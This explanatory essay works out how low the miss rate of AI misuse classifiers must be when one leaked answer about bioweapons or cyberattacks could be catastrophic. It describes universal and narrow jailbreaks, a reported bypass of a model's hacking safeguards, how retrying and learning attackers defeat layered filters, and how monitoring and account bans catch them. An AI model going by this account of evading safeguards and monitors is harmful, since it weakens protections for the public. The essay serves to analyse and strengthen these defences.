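# How reliable classifier safeguards against AI misuse must be when one failure can be catastrophic

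## What a classifier safeguard does and how it can fail

A classifier safeguard is a separate automated system that reads the requests people send to an AI model, the model's answers, or both, and blocks those it judges dangerous. Developers of the most capable language models use them mainly where they fear a model could contribute to mass harm through biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons or, more recently, cyberattacks. Anthropic added classifiers to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they covered only biological weapons at first. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released that July, had a similar system, and by June 2026 Anthropic had classifiers for hacking requests on its model Claude Fable 5.

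No classifier safeguard catches everything, and the developers do not claim that it does. Missing some cases is tolerable in most kinds of filtering, but a single dangerous answer from an AI might be enough to help someone kill a great many people, so a blocking rate that would be excellent for a spam filter may be far too low.

### The path of one request

Two kinds of safeguard can keep an AI model from giving a dangerous answer to a question about growing a virus. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes model-level safeguards, which change the model through training, from system-level safeguards, which watch or filter its inputs and outputs without changing the model. Classifiers are system-level safeguards.

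An input classifier checks the question first. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent (July 2025), the safety document published with the release, describes a two-tier check. A fast classifier determines only whether the text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model classifies the material using OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats, which ranges from general scientific explanation to outright help with weapons. The reasoning model checks only the text that the fast classifier flags, so it can't catch dangerous material that the fast classifier misses.

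A question that gets past the input check reaches the model, which may still refuse because developers train it to. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weaponisation, then tested it on prompts from people with biosafety-relevant doctorates who were trying to break it. With this training alone, the release candidate responded safely 87.9% of the time, which left the classifiers to catch the other 12.1%.

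An output classifier then checks the answer as the model writes it. Some answers look innocent out of context, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a newer generation of these systems, describes an "exchange classifier" that checks each stretch of output together with the conversation that led to it. An agent, a model that can browse the web and operate software, produces more than a final answer, and OpenAI's monitors also scan ChatGPT agent's calls to outside tools.

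When a classifier flags a request, the simplest response is to block it. Another is fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. For example, hacking requests blocked on Anthropic's Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The system can also keep the conversation for later review by what Anthropic calls offline monitors. These perform better than real-time classifiers because they aren't bound by the same time and computing limits, but they cannot intervene right away. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to find and ban people who try to get help with biological weapons, and in extreme cases it may notify law enforcement.

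A dangerous answer therefore reaches the user only if the input check, the trained refusal and the output check all fail on the same request. These layers provide more protection if they fail for different reasons. The Frontier Model Forum asks for layers with "uncorrelated failure modes", but using several layers does not guarantee this. FAR.AI, a research organisation that spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, found three partial vulnerabilities that overcame some layers but not others. It also warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

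### Miss rate, false positive rate and threshold

Each request is either dangerous or harmless, and the safeguard either blocks it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives illustrative counts for a batch of 100 dangerous and 10,000 harmless requests.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous request** | correct block: 90 | miss (false negative): 10 |
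| **Harmless request** | false alarm (false positive): 20 | correct pass: 9,980 |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous requests that the safeguard lets through, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags or blocks, here 20 out of 10,000, or 0.2%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on how many requests of the other kind come in.

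Developers often publish recall and precision instead. Recall is the share of dangerous items that are caught, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous, which is different from the share of harmless items that are left alone. In the table, precision is 90 out of 110, about 82%, although the safeguard flags only one harmless request in 500. OpenAI reported recall of 0.960 and precision of 0.737 for the fast biology classifier on ChatGPT agent. The classifier thus missed 4% of the biology-related text in the test. About a quarter of what it flagged was not biology, but that does not mean it flagged a quarter of all other conversations.

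The way a classifier works links its two error rates. In the method described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), staff write rules for what is allowed and what is not, a language model generates many example prompts and answers under those rules, and the classifier learns from the examples. A classifier of this general kind gives each new text a score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, refers to "harm probability scores". The developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it.

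Lowering the threshold in the illustrative batch might lead the safeguard to block 98 of the dangerous requests instead of 90, and 300 of the harmless ones instead of 20. The miss rate would fall from 10% to 2%, while the false positive rate would rise from 0.2% to 3%. Lowering the threshold doesn't make the classifier any better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. At the lowest possible threshold, the safeguard would miss nothing because it would block everything. Anthropic moved partway toward this extreme when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

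Dangerous requests do not always score higher than harmless ones, so any threshold will produce some errors. In biology, poor engineering is not the only cause, because the same text can come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone who intends harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake venom.

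Only a better classifier can lower both error rates at once. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, retrained it and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. The announcement gives this figure as a measure of false alarms but includes no figure for misses, stating only that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on dual-use research. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from better discrimination and how much from making the classifier more permissive.

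Developers also differ in which error rate they set first. For the biology classifier on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI chose a threshold that caught at least 95% of biology-related content and accepted the resulting false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* instead set thresholds in its tests so that the system refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Setting the false-alarm rate first is a sensible way to compare two classifiers, but the developer has to accept whatever miss rate results, and the comparison does not show whether that rate is low enough.

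### Chance errors, narrow jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A classifier's miss rate combines very different kinds of failure. Some are chance errors, as when a person asks something dangerous in ordinary words and the classifier scores it too low. Anthropic says its own classifiers "sometimes fail to notice potentially dangerous content". A person needs no skill to benefit from such an error, but can't count on another one for the next question.

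A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce what its safeguards should block. Someone has looked for this kind of failure deliberately and can reuse it once they find it. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one answer or one specific kind of behaviour. Anthropic distinguishes an even milder kind that works only within the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks so as to miss fewer dangerous ones. It puts in this category a bypass that Amazon researchers found in June 2026, which got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could do the same, so the bypass gave almost no uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could get elsewhere. Anthropic was, however, judging a flaw in its own product. The US government had taken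 the report seriously enough to put export controls on the model for over two weeks, though the Commerce Department's testers later agreed with Anthropic that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

A universal jailbreak works on nearly all dangerous requests in a domain. The usual test is whether a single strategy can get answers to every question on a fixed list of forbidden questions. Anthropic used ten questions in its first trial and eight in a public challenge in February 2025. Four participants in the challenge obtained all eight answers, but Anthropic judged only one of the jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because a person can also get all the answers by using different tricks for different questions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is most concerned with "highly effective" universal jailbreaks, which leave the model's answers about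 as detailed and correct as they would be without any safeguard. It treats both universality and effectiveness as matters of degree.

An average miss rate doesn't distinguish chance errors from a universal jailbreak. If a safeguard blocks 99.9% of 100,000 dangerous requests in a year (both numbers are illustrative), 100 get through. These might be chance errors spread over 100 people, each of whom got one answer and was refused on everything else. Or they might all come from one person with a universal jailbreak, who got 100 answers in a row and could pass the method on to others. The average miss rate is 0.1% in both cases, but for the person with the jailbreak it is close to 100%, because a universal jailbreak is a common-mode failure, a single fault that defeats every layer or every attempt at once.

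### Threats that need only one answer

Whether the scattered errors matter depends on how many answers someone needs to cause the harm. Anthropic assumed in 2025 that someone without expertise would need "substantial and persistent guidance" to make a weapon, with dozens of queries over weeks or months. On that assumption, an occasional answer that gets past the safeguard is of little use, and a safeguard that makes universal jailbreaks rare and short-lived removes most of the danger. The company conceded that its protection is weaker when a little guidance is enough. It thought such threats were less likely but said it was unsure.

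A few-shot threat is one in which a single success, or a handful, is enough to cause a catastrophe. (The term is unrelated to few-shot prompting, which means showing a model a few examples in the prompt.) If a single answer can supply what a person lacked, then a hundred errors scattered across a hundred people are no longer harmless, because each person has what they need.

Spam and petty fraud are at the other end of the scale. Each message that gets out does a little damage, and the total is the number of dangerous requests times the miss rate times the damage per answer, so halving the miss rate halves the damage. The average blocking rate is therefore the right measure for these harms. If a safeguard blocks 99% of 1,000 requests for help with a petty fraud (again an illustrative number), the ten answers that get out are only a nuisance. If the 1,000 requests concern a few-shot threat,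 any one of those ten answers might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the 990 blocks would not make up for it. The risk then depends on whether any answer gets through at all, which in turn depends on how many people try, how often they try, and how good the best jailbreak is that any of them finds.

Not every leaked answer leads to catastrophe, because the person still has to act on it, and the experts Anthropic consulted describe making such weapons as skill-intensive and prone to failure. In computing, there can be fewer steps between the answer and the harm. The draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic published in 2026 gives higher scores to techniques that work on many tasks, but reviewers can raise the grade because of a single output, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

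Some test designs already reflect the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports resistance to prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads, as an average per query. For jailbreaks by attackers who adapt, it uses a stricter measure, in which the attacker gets *n* attempts and the defence succeeds only if the model avoids unsafe help in all of them. This measure suits a few-shot threat, but OpenAI ran the test with the production classifiers off, so it covers only the model's own resistance.

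Anthropic found it "difficult to identify a quantitative or precise target" for how low the miss rate must be, and settled for putting significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. It thinks making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible, which leaves open how close a developer can come. It is also unclear whether anyone could know that a safeguard had reached the target. OpenAI claimed that users of ChatGPT agent "cannot cause severe harm" by the pathways in its threat model, but accepted in the same document that someone might discover an unknown universal jailbreak after release. Shah and colleagues say, more cautiously, that red-teaming, in which testers attack the system on the developer's behalf, can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research.

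## How to work out the failure rate that can be tolerated

Anthropic found it hard to name a precise target for the miss rate, but one can be calculated from the yearly risk of catastrophe that is tolerable, the number of people expected to try each year, and the chance that an answer leads to catastrophe. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are much harder to determine. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is not true when people learn from each refusal.

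### From a tolerated risk to a miss rate

Suppose that *a* people a year seek an answer about a few-shot threat, and that each makes *k* different attempts. The safeguard lets an attempt through with probability *m*, the miss rate, and an answer that gets through leads to catastrophe with probability *h*. One attempt fails with probability 1 − m, so all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − m)ᵏ, and the chance that a given person gets at least one answer is 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. Multiplying by the number of people and by *h* gives:

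yearly risk ≈ a × h × [1 − (1 − m)ᵏ]

This is strictly the average number of catastrophes a year, which nearly equals the probability of at least one when it is small. The formula counts *h* once per person, however many answers that person gets, which suits a few-shot threat.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten attackers a year seek a dangerous answer, each answer has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the tolerated risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. With no safeguard, the risk is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or about one catastrophe every ten years. The safeguard has to cut this by a factor of 100, so each attacker can have at most a 1% chance of getting an answer. That allows a miss rate of 1 in 100 if each attacker tries once, but only about 1 in 10,000 if each tries 100 times, because the 1% limit covers all of an attacker's attempts combined.

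A safeguard designed for one try per person is much too weak if each person tries 100 times. At a miss rate of 1 in 100, each person has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and the yearly risk is about 6%, over 60 times the tolerable level.

The table shows the highest miss rate that keeps the risk at 1 in 1,000 a year with ten attackers. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Attempts per attacker | h = 1 in 1,000 | h = 1 in 100 | h = 1 in 10 |
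|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

For most of the table, the permitted miss rate is close to the tolerated risk divided by a × h × k. Underestimating the number of attackers tenfold is therefore as harmful as building a classifier that misses ten times as often. If a × h is below the tolerated risk, the developer needs no classifier.

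The formula also shows that raising the blocking rate can leave the risk of a failure almost unchanged. If an attacker has 1,000 independent tries, a safeguard that blocks 90% of attempts is almost certain to fail at least once, and so is one that blocks 99%. At 99.9%, the attacker still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Improvements lower this risk substantially only once the miss rate is down to around one divided by the number of attempts.

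### Attackers who learn

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) applies the same formula to computer intrusions. It considers a network with several defences, all of which an attack has to beat. If there are *n* defences and each fails with probability *p*, the overall miss rate is pⁿ. Adding defences therefore lowers the miss rate quickly, even when each one is weak. With five attacks against ten defences, the chance of a breach is 1 in 1,000 even if each defence fails 43% of the time.

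An AI system with an input check, a trained refusal and an output check has three layers. If they failed independently, each could miss 4.6% of attempts and the three together would miss only 1 in 10,000. Building three such layers is far easier than getting a single classifier down to 1 in 10,000, which is a good argument for using layers. But the calculation assumes that layers fail independently of each other and that attempts are independent of each other, and real attempts violate both assumptions.

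Sometimes the formula is too pessimistic. Lohn notes that a defence that stops a technique once will typically stop it again, so only attempts that really differ should count towards *k*. Retries also add nothing when all the misses come from one person with a universal jailbreak. If, for illustration, that person is one of 100 attackers, giving everyone 100 tries still gets an answer to only 1% of them, not the 63% that the formula gives. This holds only while that person keeps the method private. If it spreads, every attacker gets through, and the yearly risk in the worked example rises to the unprotected 10% until the developer fixes the flaw.

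The formula is too optimistic if attackers learn from their attempts. Later in the paper, Lohn assumes that a defence stays broken once the attacker has beaten it. The average number of attempts needed is then n(1 − p)/p, because the attempts needed for each defence add up instead of multiplying. With two defences that each fail 2% of the time, this comes to 98, whereas an attacker who had to beat both at once by luck would need about 2,500. Lohn's attacker has perfect memory, which is an extreme case, and real attackers presumably fall somewhere in between. But the gap is large enough that a miss rate measured on unrelated test prompts could be badly misleading.

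The chance of getting caught along the way limits attackers who learn as they go. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt. The probability that anyone gets through undetected is just under 5%. Doubling any one of the number of defences, the attempts needed for each, or the detection rate lowers this to roughly 1 in 100 million.

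Banning has a similar effect on the simpler formula. Suppose each attempt yields an answer with probability *m*, leads to a permanent ban with probability *d*, and otherwise has no effect. The chance of getting an answer before a ban is then m/(m + d), however patient the attacker is. For illustration, keeping this chance at 1%, as in the worked example, allows a miss rate of about 1 in 200 if half of all attempts lead to a ban, but only about 1 in 10,000 if 1 in 100 do. Permanent bans are hard to enforce, though. Lohn counts a person who returns after detection as an additional attacker, and an AI developer would have to do the same for any banned person who opens a new account.

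Because attempts are so unequal, the time and money needed to find a first bypass may describe a safeguard better than a failure rate per request, which depends on whose requests were tested. With the time to a first bypass, an analyst can ask more directly how many of the *a* attackers have the skill and patience to find one.

The average time needed to find a bypass still has to be considered together with the number of attackers. Suppose a bypass takes an average of 1,000 hours to find, with the same chance of success in every hour. This assumption is illustrative and again ignores learning. If ten people spend 100 hours each, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it, even though each spends only a tenth of the average time. If the bypass is universal and the finder shares it, the other nine can use it too.

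### What happens after an answer gets through

*h* depends on the obstacles that remain between getting an answer from an AI model and having a weapon. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the path to a deliberate epidemic into six numbers: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack takes off, and the deaths if it does. His model covers only individuals and groups of up to five people acting without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation.

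Righetti puts the chance that an attack takes off at about 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%, so on his central estimate *h* could not be much above 1 in 5 even for someone who overcame every other obstacle. He also estimates that about 20% of people with doctorates in wet-lab biology could make a virus, against 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and 0.1% of everyone else. The risk from the same leaked answer therefore depends heavily on who reads it, and a single *h* for all attackers is a crude average.

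Experiments on how far AI closes the laboratory gap have had mixed results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with an unsafeguarded version of Claude scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had fewer critical failures. But Anthropic saw no benefit from the AI in a small 2024 pilot in a real laboratory, where eight participants carried out basic protocols. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without AI.

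A much larger laboratory trial in 2025 also found no benefit from large language models (LLMs). The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial with 153 novices over eight weeks, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The participants had all the materials they needed and very little instruction. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who could also use LLMs. The difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed.

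This suggests that *h* is low for novices, at least with the models of summer 2025, but it may not stay low. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, of what participants in the trial asked and what the models answered. The models often gave wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing that held the novices back. Newer models might give better advice, and no comparable trial has yet tested a 2026 model. The trial also did not measure *h* for trained biologists, which is presumably higher.

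### DNA screening as a second filter

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually needs DNA, and many companies that make DNA to order screen the orders they receive. Gammack explains from a provider's point of view, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, that most systems compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the company looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it. This screening is also a classifier, with misses and false alarms, so it lowers *h* only to the extent that it stops dangerous orders.

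*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested nucleic acid screening against AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. The researchers made the variants with openly available protein-design software. The screening tools then in use could not detect the variants reliably and missed thousands of them. The team then developed patches, which greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to keep their function.

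In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether four patched tools could still recognise 5,505 such sequences when cut into short fragments. Two of the tools performed well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. One of the others missed too many dangerous fragments and the other flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. The result is encouraging, but the researchers used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length, so the figures don't measure how many dangerous sequences would get past screening overall. They also expect the tools to fail against designs much less similar to known proteins, though current design software appears largely unable to produce working versions of these.

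A screening tool can only stop orders that go through it, and not every company screens. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, gives two targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% of providers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the world just meets both targets and, as a simplification, a dangerous order goes to a supplier at random, the order has a 72% chance of being stopped (0.8 × 0.9) and a 28% chance of going through. Such a filter would cut *h* by a factor of about 3.6 and raise the miss rate that can be tolerated in the AI safeguard by the same factor. That is useful, but much smaller than the factor of 100 that retries added in the worked example.

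Retries are a problem here as well. If each supplier independently had a 28% chance of filling an order, someone who approached three would have a 63% chance of getting it from at least one. This is one reason Gammack writes that "one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work", and Sentinel Bio wants to keep outsiders uncertain about which suppliers are lax. A refusal is riskier for the buyer if the company reports it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a US policy of 5 November 2026 that requires certified suppliers to screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers and report flagged orders. But the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and only recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, so privately funded buyers can go elsewhere.

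Suppliers abroad may end up screening anyway. Before the policy came out, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argued that US requirements for access to the American market could lead foreign companies to comply without a treaty. That would raise coverage, though how quickly is unknown.

The values of *m* and *h* may not be independent, because an AI that answers one dangerous question may also help the user get past later barriers. Righetti's scenarios include a model that coaches people through operational planning, including how to deal with defences such as DNA screening. Joshua and colleagues say that the abilities of AI agents may already have made many screening protocols inadequate unless they are patched further. If a universal jailbreak also unlocks this kind of help, *h* rises along with *m*, and multiplying separate estimates of the two understates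 the risk.

### Added risk and open models

So far *h* has stood for the chance that a person with an answer from the model causes a catastrophe. But some people could cause one without the answer, or could find the same answer elsewhere. A safeguard can prevent only the risk that the model's answer adds, so *h* in the formula should be the chance of catastrophe with that answer minus the chance without it. For an expert who already knows what the model would say, this difference is close to zero.

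Freely available models can make blocking a request less useful, whoever sends it. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open model, the numbers that make it work, can run it without the developer's classifiers. Training the model to refuse gives limited protection because users can train it further. Once an open model gives the same help as the guarded one, blocking the request on the guarded model changes little, because the person can use the open one instead. Anthropic made a similar argument about the Amazon bypass, pointing out that weaker models could do the same things.

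Published estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones have ranged from a few months to somewhat over a year, depending on the date and the benchmark. Even the longer figure is short compared with the time it takes to change laws or build other defences. If the lag is six months, for example, a dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model with a classifier in November 2026 will be available in an open model without one in May 2027, five months before the US policy on DNA screening takes full effect. The classifier's value is then six months of lower risk, plus whatever others accomplish in that time.

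General benchmarks are an imperfect guide to this lag, because an open model may be further behind in biology than in mathematics or programming if its developer tried to keep dangerous biology out of the training data. An open model should count as comparable only if it performs similarly on the dangerous task. One that gives a correct answer half as often is not a full substitute in a field where wrong advice wastes months of laboratory work.

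When several developers use the argument from added risk, each can truthfully say that its own safeguard's failures add little, because the same help is available from the others, yet the total risk stays high. A developer deciding on its own safeguard has reason to count only the risk it adds, but a government setting one rule for all developers has to count the risk they add together, which leads to a lower tolerable miss rate.

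### Estimates with and without safeguards

There are no data on how often AI-assisted epidemics happen, so estimates rely on judgement. The largest survey of expert opinion on the risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In 2025 the institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change under thirteen scenarios for what AI could do and under various protective measures.

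The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do so until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio ran the test, OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already matched the virologists.

To gauge the effect of safeguards, the institute asked about a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median answer was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also had to keep the weights of frontier models closed and install protection against jailbreaks, and the major economies made DNA companies screen customers and orders.

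The experts in effect expected the measures to remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points between 0.3% and 1.25%, or about nine-tenths of the added risk. This is only a rough guide to what any individual expert thought, because it subtracts one median from another. The remaining 0.1 points happen to equal the tolerable risk assumed in the worked example, 1 in 1,000 a year.

The reduction can't be credited to classifiers alone, because the forecast also assumes mandatory DNA screening and closed weights. Neither condition holds at the end of 2026, because people can download capable open models and the new US screening rule excludes private buyers. The question also didn't specify a miss rate. Participants had to make their own assumptions about how well the anti-jailbreak measures would work, so we can't work out from the 0.4% figure how reliable those measures would have to be to reach it.

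The forecasts also changed with the evidence. The 65 forecasters in Parry and colleagues' second survey lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2% after learning the results of the novice trial. For a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, their median was 0.7%. The definition of "human-caused" included laboratory accidents, so part of this risk does not come from attackers, and no classifier could remove that part.

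Righetti's own model gives similar figures using a different method. He estimates a 0.15% yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. This would rise to about 1.05% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody took further precautions. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

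His numbers can replace the invented ones in the formula. The 0.9-point increase is what the AI adds when nothing is blocked, so it replaces a × h. To keep the added risk to 1 in 1,000 a year, the miss rate can then be at most about 1 in 9 if each attacker makes one attempt, or 1 in 850 if each makes 100. These limits are about ten times higher than those in the worked example. The tolerated risk and the numbers of attempts are still illustrative.

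But his 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and 0.15% to 12.75% with AI coaching. At 100 attempts, the difference between the two lower ends permits a miss rate of about 1 in 70, while the difference between the two upper ends permits about 1 in 11,000. A safeguard that meets the strict limit has to be well over a hundred times better than one that meets the lenient limit, and the evidence does not show which is needed. Coaching also takes many requests over a long period, so the one-answer formula fits his scenario only loosely and probably makes the requirement too strict.

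### Why aviation's numbers do not carry over

Engineers in other fields have set numerical targets for catastrophic failure for decades. For large passenger aircraft, American and European regulators require any failure that would destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which they define in guidance as about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion. They worked back to this target from the rate of serious accidents. Such accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems, so the rate for all such faults together was about 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults of this severity and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

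IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four levels of reliability. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, the level depends on the probability that it fails when needed. Level 1 covers probabilities from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 covers 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The miss rate of 1 in 10,000 in the worked example would be on the border between levels 3 and 4.

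That comparison makes the classifier look safer than it is. The shutdown system faces at most one emergency a year, while ten attackers a year with 100 attempts each would test the classifier 1,000 times. If each failed once in 10,000 demands, the shutdown system would fail about once in 10,000 years and the classifier about once in ten years. For systems in frequent or continuous use, IEC 61508 instead uses dangerous failures per hour, and level 4 means a rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, close to the aviation figure.

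The units can be converted, but a failure rate means something different when the failures are deliberate. A valve sticks regardless of anyone's intentions, at a rate that depends on the valve and its surroundings and that engineers can estimate from years of service. A classifier's failure rate under attack depends on who is attacking, what they know and how long they will keep trying. If someone finds a universal jailbreak, the rate can jump from near zero to near one overnight, even though the classifier has not changed.

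Random faults in separate parts are also roughly independent, which is why a second engine or a backup sensor helps so much. If an aircraft's two engines each fail, say, once in 100,000 hours, it will very rarely lose both in the same hour for unrelated reasons. An attacker, by contrast, looks for a common-mode failure, in which one weakness defeats several safeguards at once.

The numerical failure targets in IEC 61508 are for random hardware faults. Design mistakes, including software bugs, cause a failure whenever the right conditions occur, so the standard deals with them mainly through requirements on how engineers develop and check the system. A jailbreak is much more like a design mistake than a worn part, except that someone is trying to bring about the conditions for failure. Where malicious action is foreseeable, the standard calls for a separate analysis of security threats.

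Classifier developers can still start from a tolerable level of harm and divide it among the ways the system can fail. The resulting target has to specify the attacker as well as the rate, so "a miss rate below 1 in 10,000" is incomplete. A developer could try to meet a target such as "fewer than 1 in 100 people with a biology degree and 100 hours to spend will get an answer" (illustrative), but would need to revise the number whenever attackers got better tools.

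## How many requests the harm takes, and what later detection can still stop

The miss rates in the worked example have to be low because one answer is enough for the attacker. If building a weapon takes a hundred answers, the developer can let many of them through, as long as it catches the attacker before they get the last one.

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a January 2024 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes a defence based on this difference. Ryan Greenblatt wrote it with contributions from Buck Shlegeris. They argue that a developer could manage catastrophic misuse even if its models were no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time.

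### Catching the person instead of the request

The plan keeps biology out of the main model's training data. A second model, trained on biology, is available only through a separate, more expensive service, whose users must prove their identity, for example with a passport. Several different AI monitors read the requests and answers, and human experts check whatever looks most suspicious. Anyone they find seeking help with a weapon, or even trying to jailbreak the model, permanently loses access. The developer also reports suspected weapons work to the FBI.

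Suppose the experts have time to check only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, and the monitors then catch just 5% of a competent attacker's dangerous requests. Such a system would be nearly useless as a filter, since it would miss the other 95%. But if the weapon takes 100 requests, the chance that the monitors miss all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the developer has a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker by the last request.

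Each retry raises the chance that an attacker who needs only one answer will get it, as in the risk formula. The same arithmetic helps the developer when the attacker needs a hundred answers, because every request is another chance to detect the attacker.

The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of requests falls. The table keeps Redwood's 5% catch rate per request, varies the number of requests, and shows the catch rate monitors would need to keep the chance of catching at least one request at 99.4%. All the numbers are illustrative.

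| Requests the harm takes | Chance of catching the attacker at 5% per request | Catch rate per request needed for 99.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 16% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 5% | 99.4% |

This argument doesn't apply to a harm that takes only one request, so the monitors have to be as reliable as any other filter. Even the 5% in the last row is optimistic, because a human who checks the request after the model has answered it can't take the answer back.

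Redwood Research expected that making a biological weapon with an AI's help would take at least hundreds of requests and possibly thousands, assuming the AI would have to replace many hours of expert advice. A footnote describes a different threat, in which 1 to 30 requests are enough because the AI occasionally gives a really good answer, such as an excellent high-level idea or a much better pointer to the ideal source than a search engine could give. Greenblatt thought this probably wouldn't help much with bioterrorism, but he conceded that it "might be a crux" and noted that he is not a biosecurity expert.

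Anthropic assumes the harm takes "dozens" of requests, which gives monitors far fewer chances to catch an attacker than Redwood's hundreds. At 36 requests, monitors that catch 5% of requests would miss about one attacker in six. Anthropic repeated the assumption in a risk report in February 2026, when its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. It acknowledged that a non-expert might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. The number of requests needed probably also falls as models improve, because a better model can put more useful help into each answer.

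### Many attackers, and the contrast with cybercrime

A 99.4% chance of catching each attacker may not be enough if there are many attackers. With 200, there is about a 70% chance that at least one finishes unnoticed. Redwood Research raises this objection and proposes a rule to address it. If more than three FBI investigations into weapons attempts using the developer's models are open at once, the developer must shut the service down or make the monitoring substantially more reliable, for instance by paying for more human review.

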